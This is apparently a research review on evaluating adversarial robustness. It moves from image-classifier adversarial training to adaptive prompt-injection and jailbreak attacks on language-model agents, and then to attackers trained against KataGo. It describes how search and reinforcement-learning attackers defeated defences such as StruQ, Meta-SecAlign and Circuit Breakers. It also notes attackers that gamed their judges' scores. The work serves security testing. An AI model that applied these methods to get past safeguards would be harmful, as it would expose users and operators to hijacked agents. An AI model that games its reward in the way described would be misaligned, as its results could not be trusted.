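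Random starts don't fully solve the problem, either. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, training with random starts still collapsed at a budget of 10. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

The collapse is easy to detect with a different attack. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single batch of training pictures after each pass and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. With this check, plain FGSM training kept some robustness, reaching 38.86% accuracy under the full PGD test, although accuracy on untouched pictures fell to 71.14%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead added a penalty that keeps nearby gradients aligned, which prevented the collapse but made training about three times slower.

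### When the training attack was a good test

PGD training is the main counterexample. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on seven-step PGD with a budget of 8. It correctly labelled 87.3% of unmodified images, 50.0% under the training attack and 45.8% under a 20-step version. Testing with the training attack therefore overestimated robustness by about four percentage points, which is small compared with the failures of FGSM.

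Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that other attacks using only the gradient wouldn't do much better than PGD. An isolated weakness could still exist, but it would be hard to find using gradients.

Later attacks largely confirmed this. In 2020, Wong and colleagues wrote that PGD training was still robust, although stronger attacks had defeated many other defences. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite a large re-evaluation from the same year with the attack collection AutoAttack, in which only defences that trained on additional data improved on standard PGD training. Other defences had been reported to do better, but their robustness had been overestimated.

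For very small networks, the worst case can be calculated exactly. Wong and colleagues did this for a PGD-trained classifier of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was 97.66% under PGD and 96.7% in the worst case, so the exploitability gap was about one percentage point. They used a third of the training budget because the calculation required too much computation at the full budget.

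Although PGD training made the measured accuracy more reliable, the CIFAR-10 classifier still mislabelled more than half of the pictures under the 20-step attack.

### Other kinds of change

Even a perfect search tests only the changes that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier lost accuracy sharply once the budget rose slightly above the one used in training. Attackers can also make changes that this kind of budget doesn't cover, such as rotating the picture a little.

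In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on five types of change and tested each classifier against all five, using 32 combinations of type and size. Three types limited the largest change to any one value, the total change, or the Euclidean distance from the original. The fourth altered the picture's JPEG encoding, and the fifth was an elastic deformation, which shifts pixels smoothly. Training on large elastic deformations generally improved accuracy against other large elastic deformations but reduced it against all four other types. Training with the Euclidean limit transferred better. Compared with classifiers trained on attacks limited by the largest change, classifiers trained with the Euclidean limit did slightly worse against those attacks and better against every other type.

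Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that some of these conflicts are unavoidable in a simple model. Each example has one strong feature, which usually matches the correct label, and many weak features that each carry little information. An attacker who can change every feature slightly can reverse what the weak features indicate together, but can't reverse the strong one. An attacker whose total change is limited can reverse the strong feature, but can barely affect the weak ones as a group. A classifier has to rely on one or the other, and Tramèr and Boneh showed that its average error against the two attackers is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. They caution that real data are more complicated, so the proof doesn't show that real classifiers must fail.

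In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, training on several types of change usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training on each type separately. The worst case was a digit classifier trained on three types at once. It appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that don't use the gradient. Gradient masking had therefore occurred even though the training attacks took many steps, which earlier work had suggested would prevent it. Tramèr and Boneh also found that combining small colour changes with a slight rotation in one picture could fool a classifier when neither would alone, so a classifier can pass a separate test for each type and still fail against the combination.

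*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) proposes a benchmark that averages a classifier's robustness over six types of attack, including simulated fog and snow, and advises developers not to train on any of them. Keeping the attacks out of training makes the result more informative about attacks the developer didn't anticipate. *Position* (2024) reports that few researchers had studied unforeseen attacks and that little theory yet existed to predict which ones a defence would resist.

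Progress on the original problem has also been slow. More than a decade after FGSM, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that robustness to small changes in pictures remained largely unsolved, and that many evaluations of defences still lacked rigour.

### From pictures to text

The favourable result for PGD depended on conditions that don't hold for language models. Researchers had a well-defined set of allowed changes and an attack that could search it well with little computation. Rando and colleagues point out that gradients are much less useful for attacking language models, because text consists of separate words or characters that can't change by tiny amounts. They wrote in 2025 that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods. A developer who trains a model against an automated attacker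 therefore can't show, as Mądry and colleagues could, that thousands of new searches reach about the same loss.

Gradient masking applies only partly to attacking models that write emails. These models don't need the defender's gradient, so distorting it wouldn't weaken their attacks. But an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning stops improving once all its attacks fail, so the defender's training can still weaken the attack used to test the defender, as it did with FGSM.

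An email agent could also develop a problem similar to label leaking. If the training attacker's emails share a distinctive style, the agent could learn to ignore messages in that style without learning to distrust instructions from strangers. One warning sign would be that the agent completes its user's tasks more often when an attack is present than when it isn't. The digit classifier's unnoticed leaks suggest that the absence of this sign would be only weak evidence against the problem.

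The experiments on catastrophic overfitting suggest that varying the training attacks isn't enough if the attacker searches poorly. They also suggest testing with a more thorough search than the one used in training, since five steps of PGD revealed weaknesses in a classifier that had looked excellent when tested with one step.

It's less clear that language models face the conflict Tramèr and Boneh described between resisting different types of attack, because an email agent that reliably ignored strangers' instructions would resist both impersonation and hidden formatting.

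## What is an adaptive attack, and what have adaptive tests found?

Researchers discovered the weaknesses of one-step adversarial training by trying attacks that the developers hadn't used. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker goes further by studying a particular defence and changing the attack to defeat it.

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. This assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, comes from nineteenth-century military cryptography, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies it to machine learning. A developer may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. But the developer can't count on keeping the method secret.

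Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it and limited only by the *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. If the developer changes the defence after a test, the attacker can adapt again. A training attacker acts before the defence is complete, since the developer trains the defender in response to its attacks. Testing with the same attacker therefore leaves out the attack that a real attacker would construct against the finished defence.

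### Two meanings of "adaptive"

He and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers use "adaptive" for attackers who know about the defence, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine an attack by repeatedly trying it on the target. To avoid confusion, they call the first kind *defence-adaptive* and the second *iterative-adaptive*. Someone who reads about an email agent's filter and writes one message to get round it is defence-adaptive. A program that sends hundreds of messages, each time revising the ones that came closest, is iterative-adaptive even if it has no information about the filter.

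In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowing a defence adds to repeated attempts at breaking it, using MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs an agent twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same actions both times, planted text probably caused them, not the user's request. A search program with no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the first run. Once the program was given a full description of MELON, it searched specifically for such injections and succeeded in 95%.

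A co-trained attacker is iterative-adaptive during training because it learns from the defender's responses. It may not be defence-adaptive, though, because its designers may not have built it around how the finished defence works.

### Adaptive tests of image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference for 2018. The developers of each had argued that it would withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, which deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. The two that held were both forms of adversarial training, although the developers of one had claimed only about 16% accuracy under attack.

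*Thermometer encoding*, one of the six, shows that a developer who trains and tests with the same attack can overestimate robustness. It replaces each colour value with a row of on-off switches, and more of them turn on as the value rises. Ordinary gradient attacks don't work on switches, so the developers devised an attack that did and used it for adversarial training. Against that attack, the classifier labelled 80% of pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth approximation for the switches when they calculated the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. PGD training without the encoding gave 47%, so the new defence had made the classifier less robust. The developers' own results had suggested that their attack was weak, because attacks borrowed from another classifier reduced accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.

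Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a guide but did not test any defences themselves. They warn that training and testing a model with the same attack probably overestimates its robustness. This applies even to the strongest known attack, because it is probably no longer the strongest against a model tuned to resist it.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and defeated every one. Most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused one that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Several had also combined their defence with adversarial training. The combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used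 in training couldn't reliably find the combined system's failures.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences. Yet an automatic test published a month later exposed many exaggerated claims. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced this test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients.

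Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers that don't use randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier fell only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%.

Using a variety of attacks was important. One classifier was 89.5% accurate under the first version of PGD and 0% accurate under the second, so a developer who used only the first would have thought the defence excellent. Croce and Hein still recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, takes this into account. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 models and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside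 the best-known estimate of its accuracy.

### How to build an adaptive attack

The guides by Carlini and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues suggest roughly this procedure:

1. Work out why the defence is supposed to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its source code, looking for weaknesses that the original tests might have missed.
2. Attack that reason. If a complicated defence depends mainly on one component, concentrate on that component.
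3. Simplify the attacker's objective. The search needs a score that rises as the attack gets closer to success. Some developers had chosen a score so poorly that even a perfect search for the highest value could have failed to find a working attack.
4. Run the attack until its success rate stops rising. Doubling the number of steps is a simple check.
5. Test the attack itself, so that a mistake in the attack doesn't pass for a strong defence.

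Several checks at the last step can reveal a faulty attack. A larger budget should never make the attacker less successful. An attacker with no limits should always succeed, since someone who can change a picture of a cat as much as they like can turn it into a picture of a dog. Random guessing shouldn't find attacks that a directed search missed. The attack should work on a similar model without the defence. If any check fails, the attack needs repair before its success rate can be a useful measure of the defender's robustness.

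The check that puts no limits on the attacker is harder to apply to language models. For an email agent, one equivalent would be letting the attacker write the user's request as well as the planted email. If the agent still doesn't send the resignation letter, perhaps because its email tool is broken, its earlier refusals aren't evidence that it can resist instructions from strangers.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining the results of several attacks case by case. Let $s(a,x_i)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on test case $x_i$ and 0 if it fails. For $N$ cases and a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$,

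$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s(a,x_i)\;\ge\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(a,x_i)$$

The left side is the share of cases that at least one attack breaks, and the right side is the success rate of the best single attack. If two attacks each break half the cases with no overlap, the left side is 100% and the right side is 50%. A real attacker can try both, so the left side is the better estimate.

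### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they moved from image models to language models. Developers often tested a new defence by replaying old attacks, or by running a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore tested 12 published defences. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

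The tests used four kinds of attacker. Three were automated, and each repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results, selected the most promising and updated its method.

- The gradient-based attacker calculates which changes to the words would most improve its score. Nasr and colleagues consider this approach unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- The reinforcement learning attacker is a language model that gets five tries in each session, sees the defender's response and score after each, and updates its weights across many sessions. It also receives the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
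- The search attacker keeps a varied pool of past attempts. One language model rewrites them and another scores the results from 1 to 10. It had up to 800 queries per case.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions and revise their attacks, so they followed a similar loop.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attacker they thought most likely to defeat each defence. The table gives the main results for the automated attackers.

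| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Changes the model through training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
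| StruQ | Changes the model through training | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Changes the model through training | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag attacks | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag attacks | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
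| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Search | 95% with knowledge of the defence |

These rates can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different tasks and models, but they do show how little a static test can reveal. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents, but the search attacker succeeded against it in 75% of cases.

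Some defences seemed to help a little. Spotlighting reduced the search attacker's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, though it made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't demonstrate this.

The human results suggest that the automated attackers missed many attacks that work. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attacker tried, while the search attacker succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares many people with a single run of a program. Among the three individuals who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Even so, a developer who used only the search attacker would have considered nearly a third of the scenarios safe when people had found attacks that worked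 in them.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful automated attacks by hand and found that, against StruQ, the reinforcement learning attacker had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. The repetition made the model likely to echo the phrase but gave no useful information about the defence.

### Defences trained on attacks

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign matter most here because all three change the model through training. Nasr and colleagues group them together, saying that each defence's developers used hand-written rules and optimisation to generate adversarial examples, then trained on them. Circuit Breakers fits this description least well because it is mainly designed to disrupt the internal representations that lead to harmful answers, so that a jailbroken model can't finish them.

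StruQ, short for "structured queries", separates the user's instructions from the data the model is supposed to process. Its developers put injections in the data and, as He and colleagues explain, trained the model to maximise the probability of the answer it would have given without them. Meta-SecAlign uses *preference optimisation* instead. Its developers showed the model two replies to an input containing an injection, one that did what the user asked and one that obeyed the injection, and trained it to prefer the first. For both defences, the developers took the injections from templates or otherwise designed them by hand.

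Meta-SecAlign has the clearest before-and-after figures. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks, and the search attacker raised this to 96%. The 32% rate for Abdelnabi and colleagues' contestants falls between these. The tests differ, but we would expect this pattern if the model had learned to recognise template attacks, had some resistance to unfamiliar ones, and had little resistance to an attacker who could keep trying.

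The training made attacks somewhat harder. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, and when Nasr and colleagues ran the same search on the original model, the search succeeded in every case. Among the successful cases, the median number of queries needed to find a working injection was 14 for the original and 37 for Meta-SecAlign, which is still few for an automated attack.

Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ by checking whether an attacker could make the model produce a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. Their reinforcement learning attacker succeeded in every case they tried. Many of its successful attacks imitated instructions from the system's operator, which suggests the model hadn't learned that appearing in the data was reason enough to reject a command. The same kind of attacker succeeded against Circuit Breakers on all the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection.

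Adversarial training does sometimes work. Nasr and colleagues contrast defences like StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, whose developers prepared the attacks in advance, with training that optimises the attack afresh as the model changes. The main example is PGD training for image classifiers, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes as robust in practice against the kind of attack it was trained on. Co-training a language model also optimises the attack as the model changes, so the failures of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign are only indirect evidence against it.

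### Are these attackers realistic?

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) objects that Nasr and colleagues' method needs an unrealistic amount of computation, manual adaptation to each defence and access to proprietary models. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample resources because they wanted to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence which a cluster of GPUs could beat in a day doesn't offer the security that encryption does. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a classifier more robust.

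Developers can also overestimate how much computation an attack needs. One of the defences from 2018 randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its developers wrote that an attack covering all the random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that averaging the gradient over a sample of the choices was enough to cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

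The search attacker needed only a modest number of queries. Across the combinations of model and defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, the median for successful attacks ranged from 13 to 110 queries, and the success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200.

The objection is stronger when it concerns access to a live system. A company may notice someone trying hundreds of attacks. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during preliminary experiments for *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, even though they had a grant for this kind of research. Nasr and colleagues' search also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email wouldn't normally see. An attacker could sometimes get round these limits by practising on their own copy of the agent. Even so, a defence that raises the number of attempts needed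 from ten to a thousand may be worth having, provided the developer describes it as a way to slow attackers down.

Adaptive tests can also be hard to reproduce. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attacker started from a closed model, and nobody can rerun a contest with the same people in the same state of mind. This matters more when an attack fails, because readers then have to judge, perhaps with little evidence, whether the attacker was skilled and tried hard enough. If an attack succeeds, others can check it without repeating the search that found it.

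Besides static tests of its defence, *RAISED* describes an uninformative attempt to run PISmith, a program that learns injections against a particular target. For most combinations of model and defence, the program's reward stayed at exactly zero, so it learned nothing. *RAISED* doesn't count these runs as evidence of robustness, since the program might have failed just as badly against a vulnerable model.

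### Attempts at a standard attack

Language models still lack an accepted equivalent of AutoAttack, which would at least give every developer the same minimum test. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* proposes one for jailbreaks, called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization or IHO. It works in cycles:

1. An attacking model with 8 billion parameters writes short prompts for a set of harmful requests.
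2. The target model replies, and a judge scores how harmful each reply is.
3. The attacking model trains on pairs of prompts, learning to favour those that drew more harmful replies.
4. The improved attacker writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

IHO needs only the target's replies, so it can attack a commercial service or a model with a separate detector. The paper calls it "adapting" rather than "adaptive" because it learns from the target's replies but nobody redesigns it for each defence. In He and colleagues' terms, it is iterative-adaptive.

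Against Circuit Breakers, IHO succeeded on 62% of 60 harmful requests, with 512 attempts at each. The best of seven other attack set-ups succeeded on 32%, and a widely used gradient attack succeeded on none. Nasr and colleagues had reached 100% with an attacker adjusted to the defence. They used different requests and scoring, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who relied on a general test like IHO might have missed many failures that a tailored attacker could find.

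IHO also outperformed the other attacks against two adversarially trained models. On the same 60 requests, it succeeded on 55% against one model, compared with 22% for the next best attack, and on 57% against the other, compared with 42%.

Because IHO trains on a judge's scores, it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Its developers checked for this with a second automated judge and human labels, although only one of the researchers did the labelling. Automated judges overestimated attack success by as much as 213%, and the overestimate was largest for the more robust Circuit Breakers model. IHO still did considerably better than the strongest alternative after a correction for these errors.

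*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an attacker that tried to extract secrets, revising its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Across more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked the model's replies before the user saw them. This is encouraging for protecting secrets, but checking a reply for a secret is probably much easier than deciding whether the user wanted to send a resignation letter.

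*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended and undefended version of its models, then gives each attacker eight attempts at each of 108 new examples. This fits the test to each defence more closely than one attack shared by all the models can.

Another weakness of a common attack is that model developers can train against it. IHO's developers plan to release the code and the trained attackers so that others can repeat their tests. Anyone will then be able to use IHO to generate training data, and a low success rate for IHO against a model trained on that data would be as hard to interpret as a low rate for any other attacker used in training.

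## What happens when a fresh attacker is trained against the finished defender?

The most direct test of a hardened model is to stop its training and then train a new attacker against it alone, because the model can't have been trained against an attacker that didn't exist yet.

The defender no longer changes, so the new attacker can keep learning about it and approach the best response. If the new attacker succeeds much more often than the training attacker did, the exploitability gap is at least as large as the difference between their success rates. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the attacker may have had too little training, a poor starting point, or too few rewards to learn from.

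### Simple strategies that beat KataGo

Go is a favourable setting for a defender. The best programs play far better than any person, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and the rules determine who won, so the result doesn't depend on an unreliable judge. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, with the amount of search measured in *visits*. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

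Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained the attacker by having it play against KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. An untrained attacker would have lost almost every game, so it first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning often enough.

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented these passes, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

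When Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the patched KataGo, it found a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Testing with only the earlier attacker would have suggested that KataGo was now secure. The new attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

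Both attackers were weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat them. KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The old attacker then lost all 50 games against a hardened version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against hardened versions. It still captured rings, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, even though the extra search made KataGo harder to beat.

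### Nine rounds of hardening

KataGo's developer had used only a small amount of adversarial training, mostly on positions that people had chosen. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried a more thorough version. They trained KataGo and the ring attacker alternately for nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained until it stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new defender.

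By the usual test, the training had worked. The final defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacker it had just trained against, and it still beat the earlier attackers.

Tseng and colleagues then trained three attackers against the final defender. The first continued from the attacker used in the ninth round. The second started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' attacker, which hadn't yet learned to capture rings, and it never played the intermediate defenders. The third started from the finished ring attacker. The table gives their results and those of attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained against KataGo's own hardened versions. The computation figures include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

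| Defender | New attacker | Computation, as a share of the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After nine rounds | Continued from the last training attacker | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Started before the ring strategy | 5% | 81% at 512 visits; 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | Started from the original ring attacker | 9% | 91% at 512 visits |
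| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring strategy | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" strategy | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring strategy | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 |

The second attacker is the cleanest example of a fresh attacker, and took 1,401 GPU-days to train, including its starting version. The defender clearly failed against it, as the attacker won 81% of games. But the nine rounds did help, because once this attacker had stopped improving, it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The third attacker also failed when the defender searched more. Only the attacker that continued from the training loop still won often at high search, perhaps because it had much more training. The strongest test came from the least independent attacker, which is a good reason to use several starting points.

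In rounds five, six and eight, the newly trained attacker did relatively poorly against the defender it was meant to exploit. The final attacker later beat all three of those defenders, even when the defenders searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these defenders had been no more robust than the last one, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. A single fresh-attacker test in one of those rounds could easily have made the defender look more robust than it was.

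All the attacks on the nine-round defender involved rings, so none was a new kind of attack. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences barely matter to a person, who can defend by capturing the group inside the ring first. The defender had learned to handle the particular rings it had met, but didn't generalise well to others.

The gift strategy, used against KataGo's own December 2023 version, was a new kind of attack. KataGo gave the attacker two stones for no benefit, then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, cites this as an example of how hard it is to secure a system against changing tactics.

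Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's type of neural network caused the vulnerability. They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and an attacker trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again using rings. They suspect self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may give a program little reason to explore unusual positions. If so, co-training could have a similar problem whenever attacker and defender share a model.

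Adversarial training might still work despite the Go results. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, if researchers could find attacks with less compute. An email agent may also be easier to defend than KataGo, because it can ignore a stranger's instructions, while KataGo has to answer its opponent's moves.

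### A fresh attacker for a language model

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller relative of the model that Nasr and colleagues' search attacker defeated. The attacker, a language model with 4 billion parameters, had access to the defender's replies but not its weights. It trained on only 100 examples from one question-answering dataset.

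Yin and colleagues then tested the attacker on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which it hadn't trained on. It succeeded 87% of the time with one attempt and almost every time with ten. The two sets of hand-written attacks succeeded 4% and 7% of the time, so a static test would have made the defence look very good.

An ordinary reinforcement learning attacker would also have made it look good. Yin and colleagues trained one with a standard method called GRPO, using the same starting model and the same 100 examples, and it succeeded only 5% of the time on one attempt and 13% on ten. GRPO generates a group of attacks for each example and compares their rewards. With a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, each attack gets the score

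$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attacks with positive scores more likely and attacks with negative scores less likely. If every attack in the group fails, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing.

Rare successes can also lead to mode collapse, because the attacker tends to copy the few prompts that happened to work. The paper's program, PISmith, rewards variety when successes are scarce and gives those successes more weight. Removing either change lowered the single-attempt success rate, to 9% without the reward for variety and to 57% without the extra weight.

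Better training data for the attacker also made a large difference. After training on only one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, PISmith succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo 24% of the time with one attempt and 38% with ten. When Yin and colleagues added training tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the rates rose to 52% and 75%. The defender was the same in both tests, so the first result overstated its robustness.

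### When every attack fails

PISmith's improvements can't help an attacker that never succeeds. Some members of the same team met this problem when they attacked newer models, as Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Climbing the Hill*. If each attack on an example has probability $s$ of succeeding, the probability that a group of $K$ attacks includes both a success and a failure is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

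For groups of ten, this is about 89% when $s$ is 20% but only 1% when $s$ is 0.1%, so nearly all the attacker's training in the second case would be wasted.

Yin and colleagues trained PISmith directly against two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. It never succeeded against either in 560 test cases from AgentDyn, even with ten attempts per case. They then kept the training method and tasks the same but trained the attacker against increasingly robust models, first GPT-5-nano, then Luna and finally Terra. This attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. The attacker had therefore failed earlier because it could not get started when trained directly against these models.

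The attacker's success depended heavily on the order of the models it trained on. When it trained on GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano before moving to Luna, it succeeded in only 1.4% of Luna's cases. When it skipped Luna and went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra, it succeeded in 1.6% of Terra's. Learning to beat an easy model may therefore not help an attacker against a harder one.

Yin and colleagues suggest freezing the attacker before each stage and testing whether it ever succeeds against the next model, a check that takes little compute. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After it also trained on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which was enough for the Terra stage to work. They caution that 1,800 failures don't prove that the success probability is exactly zero.

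These results also bear on OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 against attacks generated by GPT-Red. The Luna and Terra versions resisted most attackers in these experiments but failed against one that could learn gradually. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train an attacker against Sol, the most robust version. The attacker trained on Terra succeeded against Sol in 7.3% of cases within ten attempts, which may have been enough for it to keep learning.

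### Is Claude Haiku 5.5 robust?

The best recent evidence on the other side concerns Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. In November 2026, *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis) compared four adaptive attackers on AgentDojo. The paper's own attacker, AutoPI, tries techniques from a published list and revises attacks that fail. PIMiner uses a library of strategies it found in advance, AutoDojo repeatedly rewrites injections, and the fourth is the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded at least once.

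| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack, tried once | 10.4% | 4.1% (4 of 97) |
| AutoPI, revising the fixed attack | 68.2% | 6.2% (6 of 97) |
| AutoPI, trying many techniques | 42.9% | 6.2% (6 of 97) |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 5.2% (5 of 97) |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 5.2% (5 of 97) |
| AutoDojo, without the hardest group of tasks | 62.2% | 7.0% (4 of 57) |

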